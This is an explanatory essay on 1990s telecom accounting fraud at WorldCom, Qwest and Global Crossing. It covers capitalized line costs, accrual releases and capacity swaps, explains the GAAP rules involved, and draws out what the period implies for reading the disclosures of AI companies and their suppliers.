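# Accounting fraud in the 1990s technology boom and what it implies for AI company disclosures

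## What company accounts show, and why capacity went unused in the 1990s

Between about 1997 and 2002, telecommunications and internet companies in the United States built networks far larger than their customers turned out to need, and several hid the shortfall in demand with false or misleading accounts. WorldCom, then the country's second-largest long-distance carrier, recorded the cost of unused lines as an asset. Qwest and Global Crossing, which owned fibre-optic networks, traded capacity with other carriers to report revenue. WorldCom and Global Crossing both went bankrupt in 2002, and Congress tightened the law on audits and company reports that July.

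The period has drawn attention again because AI companies and their suppliers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips, data centres and electricity before most of the revenue has arrived. In *Risk Disclosure Lessons For AI Cos. From Dot-Com Era*, Connor, Huffman and Zhou (2026), three consultants at the Brattle Group, compare the two build-outs and argue that complex financing can make it hard for investors to tell how much independent demand exists. Judging whether an AI company's accounts resemble WorldCom's or just reflect an expensive business requires looking at particular entries and knowing a little bookkeeping.

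### Three statements and one hundred dollars

US public companies prepare their accounts under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that enforces disclosure law, describes the main statements in its *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007). An income statement starts with revenue for a period, usually a quarter or a year, subtracts costs step by step, and ends with profit or loss. A balance sheet lists what the company owns (assets) and owes (liabilities) on a single date. The difference is shareholders' equity. A cash flow statement sorts the money that came in and went out over a period into operating activities, investing activities such as buying equipment, and financing activities such as borrowing.

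The three statements are linked. The year's profit, less any dividends, adds to shareholders' equity on the balance sheet. The cash flow statement starts from the same profit, adds back charges that took no cash, and ends with the change in cash between one balance sheet and the next. Profit and cash flow can differ for years. *Using Financial Statements to Evaluate Investment Opportunities*, a guide from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, warns that a profitable company can still run short of money to pay its bills.

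Suppose shareholders put 100 dollars into a new carrier, which spends it all on a network on the first day. Ignoring tax and interest, the carrier then receives 60 dollars a year from customers and spends 20 on running costs. If it expenses the network, it charges the full 100 dollars against the first year's profit. If it capitalizes the network, it records an asset worth 100 dollars and charges part of the cost each year over the asset's expected working life. This yearly charge, called depreciation, is 10 dollars if the network is expected to last ten years.

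| Dollars | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 10 | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit if the carrier expenses the network | −60 | 40 | 300 |
| Profit if it capitalizes the network | 30 | 30 | 300 |
| Change in cash, either way | −60 | 40 | 300 |

Capitalizing turns a first-year loss of 60 dollars into a profit of 30 and lowers profit by 10 in each of the next nine years. After one year the carrier has 40 dollars in cash under either method. Capitalizing also puts a network with a recorded value of 90 on its balance sheet, so its assets and equity are both 130 instead of 40. Total cash does not change, but the spending moves from operating to investing outflows. An investor who looks only at cash from operations therefore sees an inflow of 40 instead of an outflow of 60.

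GAAP has rules for which costs a company should capitalize and which it should expense. A network that will serve customers for a decade is an asset, so its owner should capitalize it. A month's rent on another company's line provides no benefit after that month, so it is an expense of that month. But the carrier's managers have to estimate the network's working life. If they assume twenty years rather than ten, the yearly charge falls to 5 and profit rises to 35, with no change in the business.

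If customers do not come, a company may have to record an impairment, which is a write-down made when it no longer expects an asset to earn back its recorded value. After three years, the example network is recorded at 70. If the managers now expect to recover only 20, they must write off 50 at once, which turns the third year's profit of 30 into a loss of 20. The write-off uses no cash, because the company paid for the network three years earlier. Idle capacity is an obvious reason for an impairment, so managers with a lot of it have a motive to stay optimistic.

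### Materiality, audits and figures outside GAAP

The law does not require accounts to be right to the last dollar, but it does not allow material errors or omissions. An error or omission is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Size matters, but a small sum can also be material, for example if it turns a loss into a profit. Materiality also applies to the narrative part of an annual report, "management's discussion and analysis", where managers must disclose known trends and uncertainties that would materially affect the figures.

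Managers write the accounts. In an audit, an outside accounting firm tests the accounts against records such as contracts and bank statements, then gives an opinion on whether they present the company's position fairly, in all material respects, under GAAP. Auditors work from samples and offer reasonable assurance, which is well short of a guarantee. Connor and colleagues note that auditing standards require auditors to presume a risk of fraud in revenue, partly because of side agreements, which are understandings outside the written contract that change what the parties owe each other.

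Companies also publish figures that GAAP does not define. In the 1990s these were usually called "pro forma" ("as if"), and each company decided what to include. Some carriers reported "cash revenue", which counted the whole upfront payment for capacity that they would deliver over many years. Representative Sue Kelly said at a hearing she chaired that Global Crossing's pro forma earnings included 531 million dollars that its GAAP earnings did not (House Financial Services Committee, *The Effects of the Global Crossing Bankruptcy on Investors, Markets, and Employees*, 2002). SEC rules now require companies to show the closest GAAP figure alongside any such figure and explain the difference.

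The common modern version is adjusted EBITDA, or earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, which also excludes other costs such as pay in shares. In the example above, the carrier that capitalizes its network has EBITDA of 40 dollars every year, and the 100 dollars never appears in it. EBITDA is therefore a poor guide to any business whose main cost is equipment, as it was for the telecom carriers and is for the owners of AI data centres.

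### The fibre boom

The carriers planned for internet traffic to keep doubling every three or four months, a rate that executives, officials and journalists cited throughout the late 1990s. *Internet growth*, by Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs, traces the claim to a short burst in 1995 and 1996, when traffic did grow that fast. By early 1997 it had gone back to doubling about once a year. Doubling every three months means growth by a factor of 16 in a year and of almost 17 million over the six years to the end of 2000. Odlyzko calculated that this would require about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, for each of 500 million users, most of whom had modems that managed 28,000 at best. James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, nevertheless cited the faster rate to financial analysts in 2000 as proof that the supply of fibre could not meet demand.

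Telecom carriers based their spending on the forecast. *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, Mark Doms's 2004 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, puts capital spending by publicly traded carriers at $47 billion in 1995, $121 billion in 2000 and $49 billion in 2002. Fibre routes in the United States grew from 143,000 miles in 1996 to 320,000 in 2000. Worldwide, telecom operators installed 195 million kilometres of fibre in 1999–2001, up from 81 million in the previous three years, according to Lightwave's *More consolidation is required to balance supply and demand*. Carriers duplicated much of each other's construction because each hoped to finish a national network first. Chicago had about five long-haul carriers in 1990 and twenty a decade later.

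Better transmission equipment then made the surplus worse. In 1996 the best equipment could send 20 gigabits per second down a single optical fiber, and by 2000 it could send 400 by using more wavelengths of light at once. Capacity per fiber therefore grew twentyfold in four years, while traffic that doubled annually would have grown sixteenfold, so new equipment on the old routes could in principle have carried the whole increase.

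Many accounts of the period understate how hard it is to say how much of the fibre was in use. The Deseret News reported in June 2001 that only 5 percent of fibre in the ground was active. In *Is too much fiber not enough?*, an article in the trade magazine Lightwave, Hardy (2002) argued that people were confusing two quantities. The first is the share of strands that are "lit", or connected to working equipment, which the investment bank Merrill Lynch put at 35 percent. The second is average traffic as a share of the capacity already switched on, which the bank put at 3 percent in March 2001. A year later the bank revised its method to include backup capacity, and gave 6.6 percent for 2000 and 10.7 percent for 2002, against a historical average of 15 percent. The 35 percent figure is the better measure of how much fibre carriers were using at all.

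Low average use doesn't prove that capacity was wasted, because carriers build for peak traffic. OFS Fitel, a fibre manufacturer with an obvious commercial interest in predicting a shortage, assumed that peak data traffic was ten times the average. It multiplied the average use of 10.7 percent by ten and predicted a shortage by the winter of 2002. Merrill Lynch thought the ratio was nearer five or six, which gives a peak load of roughly 54 to 64 percent, just under the 70 percent at which planners like to add capacity. A study by the consultancy TeleChoice, reported by eWeek, found that 63 percent of routes between major cities were at or near capacity and that only four routes had a glut. Low average use and full routes can coexist because newer carriers held most of the spare capacity, while older carriers were nearly full on some routes.

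Carriers also had a sound reason to bury fibre before anyone needed it. Most of the cost is in digging the trench and acquiring the right of way, as Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* explains, so it makes sense to lay a cable with up to 432 strands and light them as traffic grows. Doms agrees that the low use alone does not show that the builders were irrational. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separates the routes that carriers owned from those they held through swaps and leases with one another, and finds excessive entry only when it counts the swapped and leased routes. On this evidence, part of the apparent overbuilding was the same fibre counted in several companies' networks.

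The fall in prices is harder to dispute. A ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 phone conversations cost 12 million dollars in 1999 and 1.8 million by mid-2001, according to the phone company IDT. Carriers had borrowed on the assumption that they could charge the earlier price. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace* (2002), Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, said that the industry had nearly a trillion dollars of debt by some estimates, and that it had lost about 2 trillion dollars of market value in two years and nearly 500,000 American jobs. Noam (2006) puts the worldwide fall in telecom share values at 4 trillion dollars.

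Share prices had come to depend on growth, and carriers needed high share prices to raise more money. When growth faltered, carriers cut prices to win market share, which reduced everyone's revenue. According to Powell, some companies then committed fraud to hide failure and even to invent growth. Much of the damage was visible before the fraud was. WorldCom's shares had fallen from the $60s to about $1 by the day before it disclosed its false entries. But the frauds probably also fed the boom. Senator Ernest Hollings, who chaired the hearing, pointed out that faked profits let some companies win market positions at the expense of honest competitors.

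### Who pays whom in AI

The AI build-out involves a longer chain of companies than the fibre boom did, though one company often fills several places in the chain. Google, for example, designs chips, runs data centres, rents out computing power and develops its own models.

| Company | What it sells | Main payer | How the payer usually records the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker (Nvidia, AMD) | AI chips | Cloud provider | As an asset, with yearly depreciation |
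| Data centre owner | Buildings, power and cooling | Cloud provider | As lease cost over the term |
| Cloud provider (Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave) | Computing time | Model developer | As an expense when it uses the capacity |
| Model developer (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Access to AI models | Businesses and individuals | As an expense |

Payments move up the chain from the customer at the bottom, so the same dollar can legitimately count as revenue three or four times as each company pays the next. When a chip maker delivers 100 dollars of chips, it records 100 dollars of revenue, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years. Combined profits along the chain therefore look strong while construction is speeding up and suffer when it slows. This happened to telecom suppliers in 2001, when carriers cut their technology spending by about 22 billion dollars on Doms's estimate, more than two-thirds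 of the decline in technology spending across the whole economy.

Some money also moves down the chain. Connor and colleagues give a simplified case in which a chip maker sells hardware to a cloud provider, the cloud provider sells computing to a model developer, and the chip maker buys shares in the developer, which helps the developer pay the cloud provider. These deals involve three or more companies, whereas the reciprocal deals of the 1990s mostly involved two, and some of the central companies publish little about their finances. An outsider reading one company's accounts may not be able to tell how much of its revenue came originally from customers and how much from investors.

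### Fraud, reporting violations and lawful accounting

None of that is illegal in itself. US law distinguishes between several situations that look similar to outsiders, and the 100-dollar network can illustrate them.

Fraud requires a material false statement or misleading omission by someone who knew that it would mislead investors or was reckless about whether it would. If the 100 dollars had in fact paid a year's rent on another carrier's lines, and the finance chief knew this but recorded it as an asset to avoid reporting a loss, that would be fraud. Prosecutors must prove a criminal case beyond reasonable doubt, while the SEC, in a civil case, has to show only that fraud is more likely than not.

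Now suppose a clerk misread the contract and nobody checked. The accounts are wrong by the same amount and investors are equally misinformed, but no one meant to deceive them. The company may still have violated reporting rules, because the law separately requires public companies to file accurate reports, keep accurate books and maintain internal controls. The SEC can enforce those duties without proving intent.

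Accounting can also be lawful but uninformative. The network is real, ten years is a fair estimate of its life, and every entry follows GAAP, but the annual report gives the reader little idea of how much of the network stands idle or how far revenue depends on a few customers. SEC rules also require a company to add any material information readers need in order not to be misled, so a report can be unlawful even if every entry follows GAAP. Connor and colleagues cite the SEC's 2005 order on Global Crossing, in which the SEC objected that filings had not adequately disclosed that certain capacity deals were reciprocal.

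It often takes years to establish which of these happened. At the March 2002 hearing, two months after Global Crossing's bankruptcy, Representative John LaFalce said nobody yet knew for certain whether the company's accounting had been fraudulent. An investor's lawsuit is only an allegation, and companies commonly settle with the SEC without admitting or denying its findings. Losses don't prove fraud either. A carrier breaks no rule if it capitalizes a real network, tells investors how much of it is idle and writes it down when the traffic fails to appear, even if its shareholders lose everything.

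## WorldCom: recording the cost of unused lines as an asset

WorldCom owned a large network, but many of its calls also travelled over other companies' lines. A call from Chicago to Paris might begin on a local phone company's line, cross WorldCom's network and end on a French carrier's line. WorldCom paid both companies and called these payments line costs. From 1999 to 2001, line costs were about half its total expenses, so analysts followed them closely, usually as a percentage of revenue.

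Three new directors, Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, later investigated how WorldCom had accounted for those costs. Their *Report of Investigation* (2003) traces the trouble to long-term leases that WorldCom signed because its engineers feared running out of capacity. Many of the leases required a fixed payment whether or not WorldCom used the lines, according to the SEC's *First Amended Complaint* against the company. When the expected traffic did not arrive, WorldCom could not end the leases without heavy penalties, and competitors were cutting their prices.

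Line costs therefore rose as a share of revenue. At Sprint, a close competitor, they averaged more than 49 percent between late 2000 and early 2002. WorldCom reported about 42 percent quarter after quarter, although the true figure was usually above 50 percent. Its finance chief, Scott Sullivan, told analysts in early 2001 that "the message here is stability". WorldCom lowered the reported figure first by drawing down money it had set aside for bills and then, when that ran out, by recording line costs as assets.

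### Accrual releases, 1999 to 2000

Bills from other carriers could arrive months after the calls. GAAP requires a company to estimate such a cost and record it as an expense straight away, with a liability, called an accrual, for the unpaid bill. If WorldCom expected a bill of $100 and received one for $92, it would pay the $92 and "release" the other $8, which means reducing both the accrual and the current quarter's line costs by $8, so profit rises by $8. A release involves no cash and no outside party, so it is easy to make without justification.

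WorldCom improperly released about $3.3 billion of accruals between the second quarter of 1999 and the end of 2000, starting at $40 million a quarter and peaking at $828 million. Some releases had no analysis behind them. The only support on file for one entry of $239 million was a sticky note with the number written on it. In other cases the accrual may well have been too large, but managers had saved the excess for a bad quarter instead of releasing it as soon as they identified it, as GAAP required. The $828 million released in the third quarter of 2000 came partly from amounts set aside for other purposes, including $281 million for taxes and $127 million for customers' bad debts. GAAP does not let a company use an accrual for one kind of expense to reduce another kind of expense.

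Several employees objected. When David Myers, the controller, wanted $370 million from the international accounts in early 2000, the manager responsible refused and would not give him the account number. One of Myers's colleagues got the number from a junior analyst. Steven Brabbs, a finance director in Britain, spent much of 2000 asking for evidence to support a $33.6 million release that headquarters had made in his accounts, but never received any.

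Beresford and colleagues say they could not establish what the right accruals would have been, but they accept one release of $60 million as justified because phone rates to India and Mexico had fallen. A group of accountants who had come from MCI, the larger carrier that WorldCom bought in 1998, also held back excess accruals and released them gradually to smooth reported costs. They thought this was prudent, but it too broke GAAP.

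In 2000, the same group shortened the time WorldCom kept accruals for late carrier bills from 24 months to 12 months and then to 90 days, which let it release more accruals. The group told the auditors, and some of its members thought that 90 days matched industry practice. A shorter period could have been a legitimate revision of an estimate, but WorldCom made both changes when headquarters was pressing for releases.

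An accrual can be released only once, so the method had a limit. In early 2001 Sullivan and Myers told managers to bring line costs back to 41 percent of revenue, a level WorldCom had reached a year earlier only with the help of accrual releases. The accountants calculated that this would require cutting domestic line costs by $1.5 billion a year and internet line costs by another $700 million. Myers acknowledged in writing that there were "no reserves to take".

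### "Prepaid capacity", 2001 to 2002

On 17 April 2001 the head of US operations told a colleague that his group had "turned over all the rocks" and could not reach the target. At that point, first-quarter line costs were on track to be about 50 percent of revenue. Nine days later WorldCom reported line costs of 42 percent of revenue.

Accounting staff at headquarters had created the difference with a few journal entries. Every journal entry changes at least two accounts, and the changes have to balance. Reducing an expense therefore requires increasing an asset or reducing a liability.

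| First quarter of 2001, $ million | Line costs (expense) | Other long-term assets | Construction in progress (asset) | Ocean cable accrual (liability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original entry, 20 April | −771 | +629 | +142 | |
| Transfer between asset accounts | | −402 | +402 | |
| Accrual release | | −227 | | −227 |
| Net effect | −771 | 0 | +544 | −227 |

The manager who made the original entry called the amounts "Prepaid Capacity Costs", a term she took from a one-page list of figures and account numbers. A superior explained that they were "parking" the costs in the long-term assets account until they decided where to put them. WorldCom had never capitalized its operating line costs before this quarter, and its accounting policy prohibited it.

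WorldCom capitalized $544 million of line costs in that quarter, then $560 million, $743 million, $841 million and $818 million in the next four. Staff made the entries after each quarter ended, shortly before the company announced its results. In the third quarter of 2001, Myers gave the director who reported capital spending a note that read "[a]ssume $742 million". WorldCom recorded the fourth quarter's amount as furniture and fixtures.

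The first two quarters' costs went into construction in progress, an account for unfinished projects. A company does not depreciate an asset until it is ready for use, so at first these costs did not reduce profit. In August 2001, when the auditors were planning to test that account, staff moved the first quarter's $544 million into ten new "fiber optic cable" assets of exactly $54.4 million each, plus a small remainder. They tagged the assets "SS Capacity", for Scott Sullivan.

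The table compares the pre-tax results that WorldCom reported with those in the SEC's amended complaint. The fourth-quarter figures are the full-year figures minus those for the first three quarters.

| $ million | Reported pre-tax result | Corrected for false line-cost entries |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2001 | 988 | 217 |
| Q2 2001 | 159 | −401 |
| Q3 2001 | 845 | 102 |
| Q4 2001 | 401 | −540 |
| Full year 2001 | 2,393 | −622 |
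| Q1 2002 | 240 | −578 |

Other documents give slightly different losses. Beresford and colleagues calculate a loss of $440 million for the fourth quarter of 2001, because they reverse only the capitalized costs and not a separate $100 million accrual release. The SEC's *Complaint* of June 2002 used WorldCom's first count of the false entries and reported losses of $662 million for 2001 and $557 million for the first quarter of 2002. All three versions show a loss in both periods, where WorldCom had reported a profit.

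EBITDA did not protect investors, because capitalized costs are never deducted from it. When it disclosed the transfers, WorldCom (2002) said that EBITDA for 2001 would have been $6.339 billion without them, which implies that it had reported about $9.4 billion. The transfers also inflated reported capital spending. In the first quarter of 2001, WorldCom reported $2.235 billion in capital spending but spent $1.691 billion. Sales representatives from Nortel, an equipment maker, asked WorldCom's network planners why Nortel wasn't getting its share of the reported spending.

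### When the cost of unused capacity is an asset

After the company's internal auditors found the entries in June 2002, Sullivan defended them by appealing to matching, the practice of trying to record costs in the same period as the revenue they help produce. According to WorldCom's *Revised Statement Pursuant to Section 21(a)(1)*, he told directors that WorldCom had signed long-term contracts for capacity before it had the customers, and that it should not expense the unused part until the related revenue came in. In a two-page memorandum, he added that management had expected demand to keep growing eightfold a year. That rate is equivalent to doubling every four months, which Odlyzko had shown to be out of date.

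Some directors who weren't accountants found this treatment reasonable, and it has some economic logic. A carrier that buys capacity early is investing in future business. If WorldCom had laid its own fibre, it would have recorded the cost as an asset, and nobody would have objected because the fibre was unused.

But the argument fails because the payments for unused lines did not meet the definition of an asset. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes GAAP, then defined assets as probable future economic benefits that a company controls as a result of past transactions. Suppose WorldCom leased a line for ten years at a million dollars a month, and the line was empty throughout March 2001. The March payment bought the use of the line for that month only, and by April that right had expired. WorldCom might well fill the line in 2003, but it would pay for 2003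 separately, so the March payment had no remaining future benefit. Matching helps a company decide when to expense the cost of something that still has value, but it cannot give value to a right that has expired.

The accounting treatment therefore depends on what the company has paid for and whether any of it remains, not on whether customers are using it.

| What the company has paid for | Treatment under GAAP |
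|---|---|
| This month's use of a leased line | Expense this month, even if the line is empty |
| Use of a line in later months, paid in advance | Asset until those months arrive, then an expense |
| Fibre or equipment that it is still building | Asset, with no depreciation until it is ready for use |
| Fibre or equipment that it owns and could use now | Asset, with depreciation even while idle, and an impairment if it won't earn back its recorded value |

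WorldCom's costs belonged in the first row, although the label "prepaid capacity" implied that they belonged in the second. An idle AI chip that a company owns belongs in the last row.

Since 2019, GAAP has required US public companies to record most leases of more than a year on the balance sheet, with an asset for the right to use the property and a liability for the payments. An investor may therefore see an asset for leased capacity that would not have appeared in 2001. Companies still expense an ordinary operating lease in roughly equal amounts over its term, whether or not they use the capacity.

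Under these rules, two carriers with the same amount of empty capacity can report different profits, depending on whether they own it or rent it. But an owner has to record an impairment if the expected customers don't come, and Sullivan's theory implied the same for the line costs he had recorded as assets. He told directors that he could no longer support the balances because revenue had fallen in early 2002, and that he had planned to write them down in the second quarter. He had earlier suggested that he would include them in a large restructuring charge. Had he done so, the write-down would have looked to investors like an ordinary loss on a network that nobody needed.

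Sullivan's theory also fails to explain the amounts capitalized. In early 2001, managers looked for the cost of excess capacity at his request and found about $971 million of possible deferrals for the whole year, many of which they doubted. WorldCom capitalized almost $2.7 billion that year. Sullivan's memorandum contained no calculations and did not explain why the cost of unused lines had been recorded as furniture. Beresford and colleagues conclude that the only consistent result of the entries was a ratio of 42 percent.

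There is also direct evidence that Sullivan's subordinates knew the accounting was wrong. In July 2000 an accountant suggested holding the cost of unused capacity in a "prepaid account". Buford Yates, the director of general accounting, wrote to Myers that he couldn't see "a logical path for capitalizing excess capacity". They rejected the idea, but less than a year later they helped carry it out. Myers admitted in June 2002 that he had no support for the entries. Both KPMG, the new auditor, and Arthur Andersen, the previous auditor that had missed the entries, rejected Sullivan's reasoning, and the board fired him.

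### Revenue entries

WorldCom also overstated its revenue, though by much less. Beresford and colleagues identify $958 million of improper revenue between early 1999 and early 2002 and another $1.107 billion that their accounting advisers considered questionable. Together, these amounts are less than 2 percent of the roughly $110 billion in revenue that WorldCom reported over the period.

Small amounts mattered because investors valued WorldCom for growing by more than 10 percent a year. In the third quarter of 1999, its internal report showed revenue of $8.438 billion against a target of $8.522 billion. After the quarter closed, staff drew up thirteen entries totaling the $84 million shortfall, and WorldCom announced growth of 11 percent instead of 9.9 percent. By 2001, staff called the exercise "Close the Gap" and kept a running list of accounting "opportunities".

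One of the largest items was a charge to customers who used less than their contracts required. WorldCom usually did not make customers pay it, and never collected more than a single-digit percentage of what it billed. It had therefore offset nearly all of these bills with a reserve and recorded revenue only when customers paid. In the second quarter of 2000 it turned about $100 million of the reserve into revenue. The last $9,748,245 of that raised adjusted earnings from 45.32 to 45.52 cents a share, which WorldCom could round up to the 46 cents that analysts expected.

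By the next quarter the reserve was empty, so WorldCom recorded $133 million of these bills as revenue and the same amount as bad debt expense, which made revenue growth look better. From 2001 it also recorded more than $215 million of customer credits as miscellaneous expenses, when it should have subtracted them from revenue. Neither practice changed profit, so an investor who checked only profit would have missed both.

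### The totals and the write-offs

Accounts of the fraud give totals from $3.5 billion to $11 billion. Most of the differences come from what each total includes.

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $3.506 billion | Line costs that WorldCom capitalized from early 2001 to early 2002 |
| $3.852 billion | WorldCom's announcement of June 2002, which also took in some other line-cost entries from the same quarters |
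| $7.182 billion | The June total plus $3.330 billion that WorldCom announced in August 2002 |
| $7.329 billion | All improper reductions of line costs from 1999 to early 2002, in the board's report |
| $9.250 billion | The same line costs plus revenue, overheads and other items, in the board's report |

The August addition consisted mainly of accrual releases. *Second Interim Report of Dick Thornburgh, Bankruptcy Court Examiner* (Thornburgh, 2003) puts these at $2.3 billion. News coverage of the later criminal trial often used a figure of $11 billion. That figure doesn't match any line in the board's report, and adding the questionable revenue to the $9.250 billion gives only $10.36 billion, so it is probably a loose later estimate.

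None of these totals exactly equals the amount by which WorldCom overstated its profit. Some of the revenue entries only moved sums from one line of the accounts to another, and an entry that staff made improperly might still have been partly correct. The board's report lists $5.9 billion of improper reductions to line costs for 2000 and 2001, while the final restatement corrected line costs for those years by $4.8 billion, according to MCI (2004), as WorldCom was called when it emerged from bankruptcy.

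WorldCom also wrote down about $80 billion of assets in March 2003, a much larger amount than the false line-cost entries, and it would have had these losses even if every entry had been honest. WorldCom (2003) wrote off all $45 billion of its goodwill, which is what a buyer pays for a company beyond the value of its identifiable assets. It also cut its property, equipment and other intangible assets from $44.8 billion to about $10 billion, as Converge Digest reported. WorldCom had paid boom prices for other carriers, mostly in its own shares, and had built or bought networks that were no longer worth what they had cost.

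The timing of the write-offs is more suspicious. The restatement lowered WorldCom's pre-tax results for 2000 and 2001 by $74.4 billion, of which $59.8 billion was impairments. The corrected accounts therefore place most of the loss of value in years for which WorldCom had reported profits, but shareholders learned of it only after the company was bankrupt. The board's investigators did not examine impairments, and the SEC's case concerned expenses, so the late write-downs have been shown to be a very large accounting error but not fraud. The proven fraud accounts for a small part of the restatement.

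### The convictions

The investigators could not interview Sullivan, Myers, Yates or Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive. They found clear evidence that Ebbers knew of devices to raise reported revenue, including a June 2001 voicemail in which Sullivan told him the figures already contained "accounting fluff". They had only second-hand evidence that he knew about the capitalized line costs. Sullivan had told a director that Ebbers knew the amount to within $100 million. The Department of Justice's indictment of Ebbers alleged that he and Sullivan met at the end of each reporting period to review preliminary results, including line costs.

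Sullivan pleaded guilty in 2004 and testified against Ebbers, who told the jury that he had left the accounting to Sullivan. The jury convicted Ebbers in March 2005 of securities fraud, conspiracy and making false filings, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Sullivan received five years. Myers, Yates and two accountants who had worked under them, Betty Vinson and Troy Normand, also pleaded guilty. Vinson, who had made several of the entries, went to prison for five months.

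Ebbers argued on appeal that prosecutors should have had to prove a violation of GAAP. The appeals court disagreed in 2006, holding that deliberately misleading investors about something material is enough for a conviction. However, it said an honest attempt to follow GAAP can be evidence that a defendant did not intend to deceive.

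## Qwest and Global Crossing: trading network capacity to report revenue

Qwest and Global Crossing traded spare network capacity to report revenue, whereas WorldCom's largest false entries hid costs. As demand weakened in 2000 and 2001, other carriers would often buy capacity from the two companies only if they bought a similar amount in return. Both agreed to many such deals, which helped them meet targets that stock analysts followed. The SEC later charged Qwest with fraud and collected a $250 million penalty. It accused Global Crossing only of inadequate disclosure and did not fine it.

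### When the seller has earned the money

Carriers usually sold capacity as an indefeasible right of use (IRU), an irrevocable right to use a given fibre or amount of capacity for a set period, often 20 years or more. The buyer typically paid the full price at the start, while the seller continued to maintain the network. An IRU therefore has features of both an asset sale and a long-term lease.

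Morrissey (2002), the SEC's deputy chief accountant, explained in *Testimony Concerning Telecommunications Accounting Issues* how carriers were supposed to decide between the two. An IRU is a lease only if the buyer gets the right to use specific equipment, such as a particular fibre or wavelength of light. If the seller promises only a certain amount of capacity somewhere on its network, it is providing a service and must spread the revenue over the contract. Even with a lease, the seller can record the full price at once only if the buyer takes on substantially all the benefits and risks of ownership, which makes it a sales-type lease. Under any other lease, the seller records the price gradually, as rent.

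Recording the revenue at once became harder to justify after June 1999, when the Financial Accounting Standards Board issued guidance that in effect treated network assets as real estate. A lease of real estate counted as a sale only if legal title passed to the buyer. Many carriers concluded that they could not transfer title and began to spread the revenue from new IRUs over time. Global Crossing also spread its revenue, but Qwest continued to record the full price at once.

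### Two carriers and $100 million

Suppose two carriers, Northern and Southern, each sell the other 20 years of capacity for $100 million and pay on the same day. Neither gains any cash. If Northern treats its sale as complete, it records $100 million of revenue at once. It also records the capacity it bought as an asset, and records $5 million of the cost as an expense each year for 20 years. Southern can do the same. For simplicity, the table leaves out what Northern originally spent on the capacity it sold, and assumes that it earns nothing from the capacity it bought.

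| Northern's accounts, $ million | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 20 | 20-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue if recorded at once | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Cost of the capacity bought | −5 | −5 | −100 |
| Profit if revenue is recorded at once | 95 | −5 | 0 |
| Profit if revenue is spread over 20 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Net cash from the two deals | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Charges over the next 19 years cancel the first-year profit of $95 million, so a carrier that wants to keep growing has to do a larger swap the following year. EBITDA rises by the full $100 million, and the later charges never reduce it. Cash flow from operations also rises by $100 million because the payment to Southern counts as investment.

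A swap like this can make business sense. If Northern has spare capacity across the Atlantic and Southern has some across the Pacific, swapping lets both reach new customers without laying a cable. But having a good reason for a swap does not mean a company can count it as revenue. GAAP generally required companies to record exchanged assets at fair value. If a company exchanged similar productive assets, however, it had to record the new asset at the old one's book value and report no revenue.

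Carriers usually wrote two separate contracts and paid each other in cash, which made a swap look less like an exchange. Morrissey said that "check swapping" should not change the accounting if it had no economic substance. To record revenue from a swap at fair value, a carrier had to conclude that it would not resell the new capacity in the same line of business, that this capacity was dissimilar to what it had given up, and that it could determine the fair values within reasonable limits. Two carriers exchanging fibre for fibre would struggle to show that the capacity was dissimilar.

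### Qwest

Qwest started as a construction company that planned to build a fibre network and then sell the whole business. Joseph Nacchio, who became chief executive in 1997, decided instead that Qwest would keep 48 fibre strands in each cable to provide communications services and sell the others as IRUs. Qwest told investors that it was becoming a provider of internet and data services, whose customers pay every month. Investors valued this recurring revenue more highly than one-time sales of fibre.

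The SEC (2004) alleged that Qwest fraudulently recognized more than $3.8 billion of revenue between 1999 and 2002 and left out $231 million of expenses. It objected to how Qwest described its IRU sales and when Qwest recorded them.

In March 2005 the SEC sued Nacchio and six other former executives, alleging that from July 1999 Qwest included one-time sales of IRUs and equipment in "data and Internet services" revenue without telling investors. These sales made up 26 percent of Qwest's revenue in 1999 and almost 30 percent in the first half of 2000. In June 2000 Qwest used its highly valued shares to buy US West, a much larger local phone company, and one-time sales fell to a little over 10 percent of revenue. Even so, briefing papers for Nacchio in July 2001 attributed to IRUs more than a third of the year's expected revenue growth and almost three-quarters of the growth in data revenue.

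Some accounting staff wanted to tell investors about IRU revenue, and in early 2000 they drafted a paragraph on it for the annual report. According to the SEC, the finance chief, Robert Woodruff, had them remove it just before filing, without consulting the outside auditor who had approved the draft. The next annual report stated that revenue from these contracts was "not significant".

The SEC alleged that executives backdated contracts to record revenue in the quarter where they needed it. Qwest signed one swap with the British carrier Cable & Wireless on 12 April 2001, but the contract was dated 31 March, and Qwest recorded $69.8 million of revenue in the first quarter.

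The secret side agreements mostly concerned "porting", the buyer's right to exchange its capacity for a different route later. A buyer with that right has not really taken a specific asset, so the seller cannot treat the sale as complete. Many buyers insisted on porting, and executives allegedly promised it by phone or email and kept it out of the contracts that Qwest's accountants saw. The SEC counted seven such deals, with more than $366 million of revenue. In December 2000, Qwest did not have the capacity that Cable & Wireless wanted, so it promised "a full and fair trade" later by email, and Cable & Wireless paid $109 million for something else.

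Qwest also had to buy capacity to sell it. In the first half of 2001 it bought about $289 million of capacity on East Asian cables and recorded about $288 million of revenue from the capacity it sold in exchange. The SEC alleged that Qwest needed at most a third of what it bought. In a later swap with Enron, it bought $308 million of unlit fibre, though an internal analysis had described most of it as having only "scrap value".

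The SEC put Qwest's revenue from swaps at $312 million in 1999, $506 million in 2000 and $674 million in 2001. The total, $1.49 billion, is about half of the roughly $3 billion that the SEC said Qwest had wrongly recorded from all IRUs. It is also about 39 percent of the $3.8 billion in the 2004 case, though this comparison is rough because the figures come from different lawsuits. Swaps therefore made up less than half of the alleged fraud, and much of the rest came from ordinary one-way sales of capacity.

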